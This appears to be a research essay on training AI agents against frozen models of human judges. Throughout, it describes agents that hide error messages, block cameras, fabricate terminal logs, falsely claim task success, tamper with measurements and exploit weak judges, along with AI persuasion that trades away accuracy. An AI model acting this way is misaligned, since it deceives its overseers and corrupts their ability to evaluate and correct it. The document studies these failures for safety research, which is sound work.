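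In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 political conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's opinion. At each turn of an ordinary conversation, a chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one this reward model scored highest. This is best-of-n with a model of a human as the judge, and with 12 drafts it moves each reply only about 1.6 nats from the chatbot's usual behavior.

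Using the reward model to select drafts moved real people's opinions by an extra 2.32 percentage points when the chatbots were built on two open models. The smaller chatbot's effect rose from about 6 points to 9. The average gain for commercial models was only 0.63 points, possibly because their drafts were more alike and the reward model had less to choose from. Selection also increased the number of factual claims the open models made. Across the study, methods that made chatbots more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

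Hackenburg and colleagues set out to persuade people, but an agent rewarded according to a simulated user's final verdict would benefit from the same kind of reply whenever changing the user's opinion improves the verdict. Designers can reduce this incentive by having a copy of the simulated user, with its original opinions, score the transcript. The transcript may still mislead that copy, as it would mislead a new reader.

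### What a frozen model protects

Training against a model does spare real people. In the game with two squares, Dezfouli and colleagues tried 18 configurations of the adversary, each for up to 900,000 training iterations, without using human participants. Designers can also reset a simulated person and collect its verdict with and without a conversation, which lets them estimate the influence shift for that individual. With live judges, they have to compare different people, because a real person can't be reset.

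A model of a human judge also allows a much deeper search than a live judge, who is slow and expensive to query. Dezfouli and colleagues note that training their adversary directly on people would have been impractical, because people respond slowly and the adversary needed so many trials. A model removes that limit for everyone, including anyone looking for ways to exploit people.

The protection from resetting the model also ends when the agent is deployed, because the agent keeps whatever it learned in training. Users will notice at once if it learned to write meaningless strings, but outputs that exploit a weakness they share with the model may mislead them too, as experiments with trained language models have found.

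### A judge with more time and information

Designers might avoid copying human weaknesses by modeling a better judge, such as the same person with a week to think and access to every relevant source. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, distinguish what people want on reflection from procedures for evaluating it, such as approval given with limited time and information. They class all human models as such procedures. An idealized judge is meant to bring the procedure closer to what people want on reflection.

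Let H\* be the verdict of the idealized judge. Then

V − M = (V − H\*) + (H\* − M)

The flattering report in the earlier example had a true value of 3, and the person gave it an 8. Suppose the same person would give it a 4 after checking the sources for a day. If the designers train a model on ordinary verdicts and instruct it to imagine a day of checking, it may still return 8. If it does, idealizing the judge leaves the total error at −5 and only reclassifies −4 of it from human flaw to model error.

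The relabeling is useful if the designers act on it. They can pay people to spend a day on a sample of reports, compare their verdicts with the model's, and train the model on the difference. These verdicts are expensive, so there will be few of them, and a model trained on little data makes larger errors. The idealized judge is better only if it reduces the human flaw by more than it increases the model's error.

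Evidence that more careful judgment helps is mixed. Elsayed and colleagues' images misled people who saw them for 63 milliseconds but generally did not fool people with unlimited time. But the small bias that Veerabadran and colleagues found persisted without a time limit. Zhang and colleagues found weaker format biases in a dataset where GPT-4 had rated specific qualities, such as truthfulness and helpfulness, before the scores were combined. A reward model that scored several qualities separately had almost no preference for lists, choosing them 50.5% of the time, but it chose bold text 98% of the time.

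More information can also make a judge easier to mislead. Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots were most persuasive when told to provide facts and evidence, and that each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 percentage points more persuasion. Extra information helps the judge only if it is accurate and the agent has not chosen it to hide something. Extra time to deliberate also has limits. Turner and Baker expected that some plan would fool even simulated people who deliberate for 5,000 years.

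### Whether to model people at all

Kumar and Garrabrant argue that researchers should put more effort into AI systems that don't use human models. They mainly worry that human models make audits less independent. In their example, an AI system designs a city's transit network, and people inspect the design before it is built. A design that looks good to the inspectors probably is good if the system knows about transit but not about people. But if the system has also learned what people approve of, the design may look good because the system tailored it to win their approval.

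To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a system considers 1,000 designs, of which 100 are good and also look good. If 5% of the bad designs happen to look good, then 100 of the 145 good-looking designs, or 69%, are good. If the system can make half of the bad ones look good, the share falls to 18%. The inspectors are equally careful in both cases, but their approval is much weaker evidence in the second. Avoiding human models does not remove the problem entirely, because designers who keep revising a system until its designs pass inspection are also selecting for designs that fool the inspectors. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker because it acts less often.

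They also worry about mistakes in building the system. "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space," they write, so a small fault could turn one into the other. The experiments above support part of this claim. Dezfouli and colleagues trained a second trustee to make both players' earnings equal, using the same network that had taught the first one to exploit investors. Li and Yin used the same models of human decisions to find explanations that improved people's accuracy in three of four tasks. In both studies only the goal changed, but the researchers changed it deliberately, so the experiments do not show that an accidental change is likely.

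Avoiding human models is difficult because a system can also use them to learn what people want. It is hard to specify a good transit network, for example, without some account of how people travel and what they value. Even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who designed them. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge these problems and do not present their case as decisive.

Critics reply that how much a system learns about people depends mainly on its task, and less on whether a person supplies the feedback. Sales, they note, requires far more knowledge of people than physics does. Garrabrant has objected that people who judge a system's reasoning, and not just its results, also give it a lot of information about themselves. Both sides agree that systems doing tasks like physics could need much less human modeling. Limiting human modeling is harder for agents built on language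 models, which have already learned about people from human writing. Replacing their human judge with a rule, such as a database check, does not remove that knowledge, but it stops rewarding the agents for using it to win the judge's approval.

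## When the agent supplies the evidence being judged

An agent that can't change its judge can often still change the evidence the judge receives. A frozen model of a human scores a video, a log or a written summary, and the agent's actions affect the content of all three. The agent can therefore raise its score by altering the evidence, without changing anyone's mind or triggering an error in the model.

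OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case of this problem. The experiment trained agents on a reward function fitted to people's choices between pairs of short video clips. In one task, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Instead, it learned to place itself between the camera and the ball, so that it appeared to be grasping the ball from that angle.

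The reward function was already a model of the human evaluators. In a separate backflip task, the agent gathered about 70 hours of experience using less than an hour of a person's time, so the reward function scored nearly all of the agent's behavior. The robot hand earned reward because the reward function had learned from the evaluators' mistaken verdicts, not because the hand had changed their standards. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

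### What the judge cannot see

In the earlier notation, the evaluators' mistake belongs to the fixed human flaw, V − H0. But they would presumably have rejected the trick if they had seen it from the side. Let F be the verdict the same person would give after seeing everything relevant. Then

V − M = (V − F) + (F − H0) + (H0 − M)

V − F is the error that remains when the person is fully informed, and F − H0 is the evidence gap. The evidence gap is part of the fixed human flaw, so it remains however accurately a model predicts the person. If grasping the ball and blocking the camera produce the same video, a judge with only the video must give both the same score.

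### A hidden error message

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyze such cases mathematically. In their model, a person observes only part of what happens and forms a belief about the rest. Let G(s) be the return, or total reward, of a full history s, and let B(s | o) be the probability that the person gives to s after observing o. The person's score for o is then

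Σ B(s | o)·G(s)

with the sum running over all possible histories. If each history always produces the same observations, standard reward learning with unlimited comparisons recovers this score, up to a constant. The agent therefore learns to maximize how good its behavior looks.

In their main example, an agent installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point. It can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, and a hidden failure subtracts 6 points because the person dislikes the concealment. The person sees only the log. If the log ends after the driver installation, the agent may have stopped there or hidden a failure. Suppose the person considers these two possibilities equally likely.

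| What happened after the driver installation | What the log shows | True return | Person's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stopped | Driver only | 1 | −2 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | Driver only | −5 | −2 |
| CUDA failed, error logged | Driver and error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA succeeded | Driver and CUDA | 11 | 11 |

If CUDA installs successfully half the time, an agent that logs its errors earns (11 − 4)/2, or 3.5 on average, and the person scores it correctly. An agent that hides its errors earns (11 − 5)/2, or 3.0, but the person gives it an average score of (11 − 2)/2, or 4.5. Training therefore favors hiding errors, although the person would be better off with the agent that logs them.

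Hiding errors no longer benefits the agent if the person thinks more than five-sixths of such short logs conceal a failure, because a short log then scores below −4. When Lang and colleagues trained agents on a simulated person's comparisons, the agents switched to honest logging exactly at the predicted threshold.

Freezing the judge can make this problem worse. Once the agent always tries CUDA and hides its errors, every short log conceals a failure. A live judge who discovered this would score short logs at −5, and honest logging would again score higher. A frozen model would still score them at −2. Lang and colleagues show that a person who knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly would give the right score on average, though they call this case unrealistic.

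### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two ways an agent can go wrong. Both definitions use the agent's overestimation error, the average amount by which the person overrates what happened, and its underestimation error, the average amount by which the person underrates it.

An agent shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference agent if it has a larger overestimation error and gets a higher score from the person. The agent that hides errors has an overestimation error of 1.5, because the person overrates it by 3 points half the time, while the honest agent's overestimation error is zero.

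An agent shows overjustification if it has a smaller underestimation error than the reference agent but a lower true return. It gives up some true return so that the judge underestimates it less. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work to an advisor, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

The software example produces overjustification if installing CUDA succeeds only 10% of the time and the person thinks 90% of short logs conceal a failure. The best choice is to stop after installing the driver, for a return of 1, but the person would score that log at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with full logging has an average return and score of −2.5, so training favors it. The agent makes an attempt that will probably fail because the log of a visible failure looks less suspicious to the person than a short log.

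Suppose one agent has the best possible true return but not the best score, and another has the best score but not the best return. Lang and colleagues prove that if each history always produces the same observations, the best-scoring agent must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the other. For any agent, the average score minus the average true return equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error. This difference is larger for the best-scoring agent because it has a higher score and a lower true return. It must therefore have a larger overestimation error (deceptive inflation), a smaller underestimation error (overjustification) or both.

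The theorem applies equally to a frozen model that predicts the person perfectly, because the proof depends only on the scores.

### Modeling what the person believed

Designers who knew what the person believed could interpret the verdicts better. Lang and colleagues tested this on four versions of two installation tasks by giving the learning algorithm the simulated person's exact beliefs. The algorithm then found the truly best behavior in three versions, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. Standard learning failed in all four.

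The table shows the version that still failed. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. The comparisons therefore reveal only the average value of these two outcomes, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is. The algorithm can fit the comparisons perfectly while assigning a very high value to success with suppression, which encourages the agent to suppress errors.

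People also don't form beliefs about every detail of a long history. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) suggests modeling their beliefs about features instead, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. The person's verdict is then a sum over features, each weighted by how strongly the person believes it is present and how much they value it. If evaluators approved of the robot's video because they believed the hand had grasped the ball, the algorithm should credit grasping, not blocking the camera. The algorithm can infer the value of every possible history from the verdicts if the person's beliefs vary enough to linearly span all the combinations of features that can occur.

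Lang and Forré propose building such belief models from large pretrained models, but their work is purely theoretical. A belief model separates what a person wants from what they think happened, whereas an ordinary reward model mixes the two. To use it, the designers still need to know what happened. Knowing that people value grasping the ball doesn't help if the training system can't detect that the hand missed it.

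### Reporting what happened or what a person would conclude

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) look for this information inside the AI system. They imagine the SmartVault, an AI system that guards a diamond. A predictor forecasts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system picks a sequence whose predicted video people would rate highly. One such sequence might replace the diamond with a fake. To forecast the video correctly, the predictor would probably have to represent the swap internally, even though the video doesn't show it.

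The designers add a reporter, a network that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train the reporter on simple scenarios in which people are confident of the answer. Training could produce two very different reporters:

- A direct translator converts the predictor's information about the room into an answer. After the swap, it answers no.
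- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions. After the swap, it answers yes.

If people label every training example correctly, both reporters, the human simulator and the direct translator, fit the data perfectly. If people make predictable mistakes, the simulator fits better because it copies them. Suppose a misleading video causes people to mislabel 100 of 10,000 examples. A perfect simulator matches every label, while a perfect translator matches only 99% of them. Designers who choose the reporter that best predicts people's answers will therefore choose the simulator. Random mistakes would not favor the simulator, because no reporter can predict them.

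A perfect human simulator is a human model with no error. Making a human model better at predicting people's answers therefore makes it more like that simulator, the reporter that misses the swap.

Better labels help only up to a point. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the results knowing what they had done, while an observer might check three software vulnerabilities and miss the one the operator used. But Christiano and colleagues point out that a reporter could fit these labels by simulating a more thorough observer. That observer would still miss an attack based on physics that nobody understands. AI assistants could teach people more, but some facts might be easier to discover through training than for an assistant to explain.

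Another proposal is to reward reporters whose answers vary more. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe how a human simulator could earn this reward by choosing at random among the situations a person would consider possible.

Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe any plausible case in which it fails, so their counterexamples don't show that failure is likely. They also find it plausible that simple training would produce a direct translator, since the predictor already contains a model of the situation.

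### Detecting tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four datasets for testing this kind of detection. Each example combines a text with several yes-or-no measurements of whether some outcome occurred. The measurements are always right in the trusted examples, but in the untrusted ones they may all be positive even though the outcome did not occur, which Roger and colleagues call a fake positive. A detector must distinguish fake positives from real ones without having seen the true outcome of any untrusted example.

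In one dataset, a short program puts a diamond in a vault, and a "robber" and a "protector" then run code that may affect it. The program measures the shine and hardness of the vault's contents and checks whether a printed description mentions a diamond. In one fake positive, the protector alters the vault's code to fake the shine and description measurements, and the robber then replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock. The other datasets contain edited text, functions that may be wrong even when they pass their tests, and stories about an AI system with a profit target.

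The best detectors beat simple baselines on every dataset except the one with functions. On the stories, a detector trained on the true outcomes was almost perfect, but no other method came close. The best of the others learned from examples in which the measurements disagreed. It can learn from an attempt that fools two of three sensors, but not from one that fools all three, because the measurements then agree.

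This early work used models with at most 7 billion parameters. Roger and colleagues also created the mismatches themselves, so the results don't show how well the detectors would work against an agent that had learned to tamper.

### Agents that report work they did not do

Agents can also mislead a judge through their descriptions of their own work, a problem that Lang and colleagues left out of their analysis. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models file-review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service. Each task's files fit within what the model could read at once. A file counted as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it.

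Smyth and colleagues checked each agent's final response against a record of its tool calls and found that agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of these incomplete runs, the response was misleading because it either claimed a complete review or failed to mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. A judge given only the response would not have known which files the agent had skipped.

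Some agents forge supporting evidence. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), which catalogs incidents with coding agents, counts 86 unsupported claims about work or investigations and 53 fabrications, such as fake terminal logs. In one case, an agent crashed a program, then produced a false history of code changes that shifted the blame.

These studies examined agents after training, so they do not establish that training against a human model caused the false reports. But current model judges would reward many of these reports. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested whether five language models could identify customer-service conversations in which an agent falsely claimed success. Given one false success and one real one, even the best setup would rank them correctly only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving the judges the full task specification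 did not help. The judges scored transcripts with confident claims of completion 0.27 to 0.36 points higher on a scale from 0 to 1, whether or not the agent had completed the task.

Simple classifiers based on word frequencies did better, at 83% on new tasks. However, Advani trained them on known outcomes, and an agent optimized against one could learn to phrase its false claims differently. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that rewriting only an agent's stated reasoning made model judges accept more failed tasks, and that warnings and rubrics reduced the effect without removing it.

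False claims of success are also common when agents control robots. In *RUIBench* (2026), Claude Code claimed success in 82.1% of its failed attempts and Codex in 70.9%. The rates were lower in *CodeActionBench* (2026), at 15.0% for GPT-6 Astra and 34.2% for Claude Opus 5. Agents in that benchmark had to end each attempt by reporting success or failure, which may have made it easier to admit failure. The tasks also differed, so the lower rates are not clear evidence that the models improved.

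### More sensors

A second camera would probably have exposed the robot hand. Christiano and colleagues support using many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them against very capable systems. Suppose each of an agent's plans has a 10% chance of fooling each of three sensors, independently. Only 0.1% of plans would then fool all three, but an agent that searches 1,000 plans would have about a 63% chance of finding at least one. Extra sensors don't help if the same trick fools all of them, as a convincing fake diamond might fool several cameras.

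More signals also help little if they measure the wrong thing. An agent can carry out every action correctly and still fail the task. In *RUIBench*, agents ended 87.5% of their failed attempts by claiming success, and telling them when individual actions had failed only reduced this to 81.2%.

A model of a human judge can process many more video feeds than a person can watch, but it first has to learn what the new evidence means. The white lines helped the 2017 evaluators immediately, but a reward function fitted to their earlier verdicts and then frozen would still have contained the old mistake. Designers who add a sensor therefore need new verdicts from people who have used it, or examples with known outcomes.

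### Evidence gathered without the agent

A judge can also ignore the agent's account and examine the scene directly. In *RUIBench*, a fresh judge shown only the final camera frames recognized 70.2% of Claude Code's false success claims and 80.9% of Codex's. The agents had already received these frames, so the evidence of failure was available for most of the false claims without another sensor. The rest might have required a new view of the scene or a better judge.

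Advani's comparison suggests that outside checks also discourage false claims. In airline and retail tasks, agents falsely claimed success in 45% and 47% of their failures. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, the rate was 3%. But telecom was the only setting with such a check, and Advani cautions that other differences between the tasks could explain the gap.

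Human and model judges can both gather their own evidence. *SCOUT* (2026) uses a model judge that investigates and then rules on the final state on screen or on disk. A person could do the same, but usually not for every training episode. A reward model that only scores transcripts cannot investigate, so designers would have to add tools or use another judge. A judge that investigates may still open files that the agent has altered, so it needs some evidence that the agent can't edit, such as a log of tool calls kept by the software that runs the agent.

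*trajectory-judge* (2026) distinguishes missing evidence from poor judgment by labeling each fault in an agent's work according to whether any sign of it reaches the judge. A more careful person or a better model could help when the judge receives a sign and misses it, but when no sign reaches the judge, the designers have to change the evidence.

### Checking the final state

The database checks used to train customer-service agents need no human judge or model of one. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) defines success by conditions that must hold after an action. When an agent creates an invoice, for example, the database must contain a row with the correct invoice number and amount. Checking only for a new row would pass an invoice with the wrong amount, and checking before the database updates could fail correct work. Someone also has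 to write suitable conditions for each kind of task.

These checks can also improve a model judge. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses a small set of attempts with known outcomes to rewrite the judge's instructions so that it gives less credit for claims of success. The judge can then score attempts whose outcomes no program can check.

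An agent can defeat a final-state check by tampering with the state it reads. In the diamond dataset, the measurements were also simple programs, and the protector's code defeated two of them by altering the vault. Designers can reduce this risk by running the check outside the agent's environment, against records that the agent can change only by doing the task.

Some work also doesn't change the environment in a way that would show whether the agent did it. A careful security audit and an invented one both end in a report, so a program that checks only that a report exists will pass both. The tool-call log can show which files the agent opened, but a person or a model of one still has to judge whether the report's conclusions make sense.

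## When the agent is more capable than the human model

A human model that can distinguish a careful security audit from an invented one may no longer be able to do so once the agent improves. If the model is frozen, its errors stay the same while each new agent is better at finding them.

An agent can become more capable in three ways that people often confuse. It can get better at the task itself, which improves honest work but also makes mistakes more convincing. It can search harder by trying more outputs against the judge, which helps until the judge's errors outweigh the gains, as in the curves of Gao and colleagues. Or it can get better at predicting the judge's scores, which lets it find a large error in them in a few tries. New agents usually improve in all three ways at once, so it is hard to tell which one does the damage.

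### A weak player that beats a strong one

KataGo, a Go program that learned by playing against itself, is far stronger than any person, but it can still be exploited. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained other programs, called adversaries, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. Their best adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet it loses to amateurs. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

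An earlier adversary shows how much it helps to understand the opponent. It looks ahead by predicting KataGo's replies to its moves. When KataGo examined only eight positions per move, the adversary won 15% of games using a rough approximation of KataGo and 88% using an exact simulation. The adversary's training was the same in both cases, although exact simulation also takes more computing power.

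Letting KataGo, the fixed player, search more positions per move helped only partly. The best adversary won about 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, and still won 72% when it examined 10 million. According to the project page *Adversarial policies in Go*, the same kind of attack works against several other superhuman programs.

Later defenses have had limited success. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three.

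- KataGo's developer added examples of the attack to its training. The original adversary then won no games, but further training, at 8% of the computing cost of the defense, brought its win rate back to 92%. Another adversary found a different weakness and won 91% of games.
- Tseng and colleagues put KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defense. The final version beat the adversaries from all the earlier rounds. A newly trained adversary won 81% of games against it, after using less than 5% as much computing power as the defended program.
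- They also built a Go program on a different type of neural network, a vision transformer. It lost to the same class of attack.

The defenses made attacks harder, especially when the defended program searched deeply. Against a 2024 version of KataGo that examined 65,536 positions per move, a new adversary won 56% of games.

A frozen human model is much like the fixed copy of KataGo, because an agent can try outputs against it throughout training and it never adapts. But the adversaries could query KataGo's network on any position and were trained only to win, whereas an agent in training gets scores only for its own outputs and is also rewarded for good work. The Go results therefore don't establish how often agents will find such weaknesses in a judge. They do show that high average skill doesn't prove a judge is robust, since KataGo was much better at Go, by any ordinary test, than the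 programs that beat it.

### Varying the agent and the judge separately

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, varied the strength of both the agent and the judge in 12 pairings of small models. The agents, with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters, trained on grade-school math problems. Their only reward came from a frozen language model that judged whether each solution was right without seeing the correct answer. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it initially accepted 80% of correct solutions. The table gives the results for the Qwen2.5 judges.

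| Judge's parameters | Agent's parameters | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101 to 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.5 billion | 45% | 99% |
| 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 56% | 98% |
| 3 billion | 0.5 billion | 27% | 86% |
| 3 billion | 1.5 billion | 36% | 78% |
| 7 billion | 0.5 billion | 16% | 47% |
| 7 billion | 1.5 billion | 22% | 54% |

The agents mostly learned to write fluent solutions that contained a mistake. In one solution that the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted, every step was right except the last, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31. No pairing of agent and judge raised accuracy on new problems by more than 4 percentage points, and with the weakest judge in the table, the smaller agent's accuracy fell from 33% to 9%. When Wang rewarded the larger agent for answers that were actually correct, its accuracy rose by about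 5 points. The smaller agent showed no clear gain even then, so the judge may not be the reason it failed to improve.

Wang asked whether exploitation depends on the judge's lead over the agent or on the judge's own quality. The 3-billion-parameter judge had a larger lead over the small agent than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the large one, both in size and in measured skill. If exploitation depended on the lead, the 3-billion-parameter judge should have resisted at least as long. Instead, it reached the point of accepting half of the wrong answers it would once have rejected 3.5 times sooner. This supports the explanation based on the judge's own quality, as does the finding of Gao and colleagues that agents of two sizes overoptimized to a similar degree. But 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations statistically. Size is also not the same as quality. Among judges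 with 7 or 8 billion parameters, training eroded 37% of the initial resistance to wrong answers in the Qwen judge, 67% in a Llama judge and 85% in an OLMo judge.

The experiment is less informative about agents that are more capable than their judge. Only one judge was smaller than its agent, and it could solve the problems almost as well. It came to accept 99% of wrong answers, but a judge the same size as the agent accepted nearly as many, which left little room for the smaller judge to do worse. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) uses a frozen judge weaker than the agent, and according to Wang, weakening that judge further sped up the exploitation. The paper reduced exploitation by training models to debate in front of the judge. It contrasts this with a similar study in which accuracy rose but the critic model learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticisms.

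Testing a judge in advance isn't enough to show how well it will work during training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that judges with similar accuracy before training performed differently once agents optimized against them, and that the more capable judges tended to do better.

An error also does no harm if the agent never produces the outputs that trigger it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tested a judge that accepted every answer lacking the usual box around the final result. One agent began to exploit this flaw at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. Another agent, which had not been seeded with the behavior, produced only five such answers in 76,800 attempts and never exploited the flaw.

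A more capable agent may write kinds of output that its predecessor never wrote, so a flaw in the judge that was harmless for years could become exploitable. This could also happen suddenly. In experiments reported in 2022, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt gave agents misspecified rewards and varied the size of the agent's model, how finely it could act, how noisy its observations were and how long it trained. More capable agents often earned more of the specified reward and less of the true one. In some cases the agent's behavior changed qualitatively at a certain level of capability, and true reward dropped sharply. Wang acknowledges that an experiment with only two sizes of agent can't exclude such a threshold.

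### Whether judging is easier than producing

Optimists about weak judges point out that checking work is often easier than doing it. Finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, but multiplying them to check the answer is easy. A judge could therefore be less capable than the agent and still evaluate its work well enough.

In *Variation in Verification* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues had 15 language models judge one another's solutions to problems in math, general knowledge and logic. When stronger models wrote the solutions, the judges caught far fewer of the wrong ones. GPT-4o was little more useful as a judge than a 7-billion-parameter model when the solutions came from a strong model, or when the problems were very easy or very hard. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found the same pattern in difficult open-ended mathematics, where Claude Sonnet 4 could not identify the errors of stronger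 models.

Nobody had selected these errors to deceive a judge. Strong models make fewer obvious mistakes, so the ones that remain are harder to see. The judge can still be useful, because there are also fewer mistakes to catch. Suppose an agent is right 60% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Then 82% of accepted answers are right. If a better agent is right 80% of the time, the same judge might accept 92% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. It would be twice as likely to accept a wrong answer, but the share of accepted answers that are right would rise to 86%.

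Optimizing against the judge removes that benefit. If training leaves the original agent's accuracy at 60% but teaches it to write wrong answers that the judge accepts 99% of the time, only 58% of accepted answers are right, which is slightly worse than having no judge. Turner and Baker expected the advantage of checking to disappear in this case.

Which side is right depends on the task. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of false claims. Some are easy to detect because they contradict a rule of arithmetic, a formal specification or a cited source. Others take about as much expertise to detect as to answer correctly. Even an agent that understands its judge perfectly can't pass off wrong factors of a number as right ones, because multiplying them exposes the error. But developers mostly use human models for work such as advice, essays and plans,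 where no such check exists.

### A theorem about fixed objectives

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy consider the extreme case, in which the agent knows its environment and perfectly maximizes a fixed objective that only approximates what its designer wants. They compare the result with two benchmarks. The first is the best expected performance of an agent that chooses its behavior knowing nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a robot run by an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the result of competently maximizing an objective unrelated to the designer's wishes. A very capable robot would rearrange the world to suit that objective, and little that people value would survive. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold V†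 between these benchmarks.

They prove that an agent can stay at or above the threshold only if its objective contains at least

(1/p) · D

bits of information about what the designer wants. D is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability V† and one that lands heads with probability q, where q is the value of maximizing the best unrelated objective plus half its standard deviation. To find p, take the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face, and use the outcome for which this chance is highest.

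The designer does not know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. The objective must therefore rank a safe outcome first among whichever outcomes are attainable, and a small p means it must do so for a great many sets of options. Suppose V† is 0.5 and q is 0.001, so that D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the objective needs at least 4 million bits. A person's choice between two outputs provides at most one bit, so supplying those bits through human comparisons alone would take at least 4 million comparisons. If p is one in a trillion, it would take at least 4 trillion.

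In an example from the same paper, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid. If the agent does nothing, the grid runs as before, and if it makes random changes, people would probably reject them. A competent agent might minimize recorded outages and pass its simulation tests by loosening the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and altering the simulator, which risks a catastrophic blackout. Because the danger comes from the agent's competence, the theorem in that respect supports the worry about strong agents and frozen judges.

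Some of the theorem's assumptions fit a frozen human model well and others are doubtful.

- **The objective is fixed before the agent learns about its environment.** This describes a frozen model exactly.
- **The agent knows its environment and maximizes the objective perfectly.** Trained agents do neither, and they may not aim at the judge's score at all.
- **The objective depends only on outcomes.** A model that scores a plan or a conversation may object to the agent's methods as well as to the results.
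- **What the designer wants is unrelated to what is attainable.** This is questionable, since human wishes developed in response to what the world offers.
- **The value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another.** This is the hardest to accept. Someone who objects to one blackout will object to most others, and a human model can learn that.

Marklund and colleagues relax the last assumption by sorting outcomes into groups whose members all have the same value. They argue that the required information stays enormous if the outcomes in a group can usually be reached in the same environments. But if a group is so broad that a capable agent can almost always reach some member of it, p is close to 1 and the bound shrinks to a few bits. How much information is required therefore depends critically on how well people's judgments generalize, which the theorem does not settle. Human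 models built on language models have also learned about people's wishes from a vast amount of text, so comparisons are not their only source of information.

The same paper proves a more hopeful result, which it calls Goldilocks' Law. Suppose the agent maximizes

λ · (expected score) − KL

where KL is its divergence from the best uninformed behavior and λ sets how hard it optimizes. However few bits the designer can provide, there is some objective and some λ above zero for which the agent does better than uninformed behavior. The proof requires only that some of the best uninformed behaviors turn out better than others. Too little capability brings no benefit and too much brings catastrophe, which matches the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured. However, the theorem guarantees only that a suitable objective exists, not that a given human model is one, and it doesn't reveal the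 right λ.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), a follow-up by the same three researchers, measures harm on a scale that runs from the value of deploying no agent down to the value of a world whose course is unrelated to what people want. A robot that knocks over a vase does slightly worse than no robot, so a decline in true value is not necessarily a catastrophe. By this standard, the experiments on overoptimized reward models and math judges show wasted training or poor work, but no catastrophe.

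### Improving the judge along with the agent

If a fixed judge eventually fails, designers might replace it with a stronger one whenever the agent improves. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) provides a way to work out when this would be enough. Engels, Baek and colleagues had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or resist an opponent, and gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess, a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. They then compared these ratings with each model's general Elo rating on Chatbot Arena.

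Over the range where skill matters, each role's rating rises roughly in a straight line with general ability. Let g be the judge's general rating and Δ the agent's lead over it. Let m_J be the points that a judge gains in the game for each point of general ability, and m_A the points that an agent gains. The judge's advantage in the game is then

c + (m_J − m_A)·g − m_A·Δ

where c is a constant that depends on the game. If the judge stays fixed, it loses m_A points for every point the agent gains. If both improve at the same rate, the judge gains ground only when m_J is greater than m_A. Otherwise it has to improve faster than the agent. With m_J = 0.5 and m_A = 1, it would need two points of general ability for each of the agent's.

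Engels and colleagues found that overseers gained more from general ability than their opponents did in three games: a debate before a judge, the party game Mafia, and a simulation of an AI's attempt to escape its developer. Opponents gained more in a fourth game, where they hid flaws in computer code. Where overseers gain more, their odds improve as both sides become equally more capable, but those odds can still be poor. For a chain of overseers that bridges a 400-point gap in general ability in the best number of steps, the researchers estimated a 51.7% chance of success in debate, where guessing would succeed half the time, and between 9.4% and 13.5% in the other three games.

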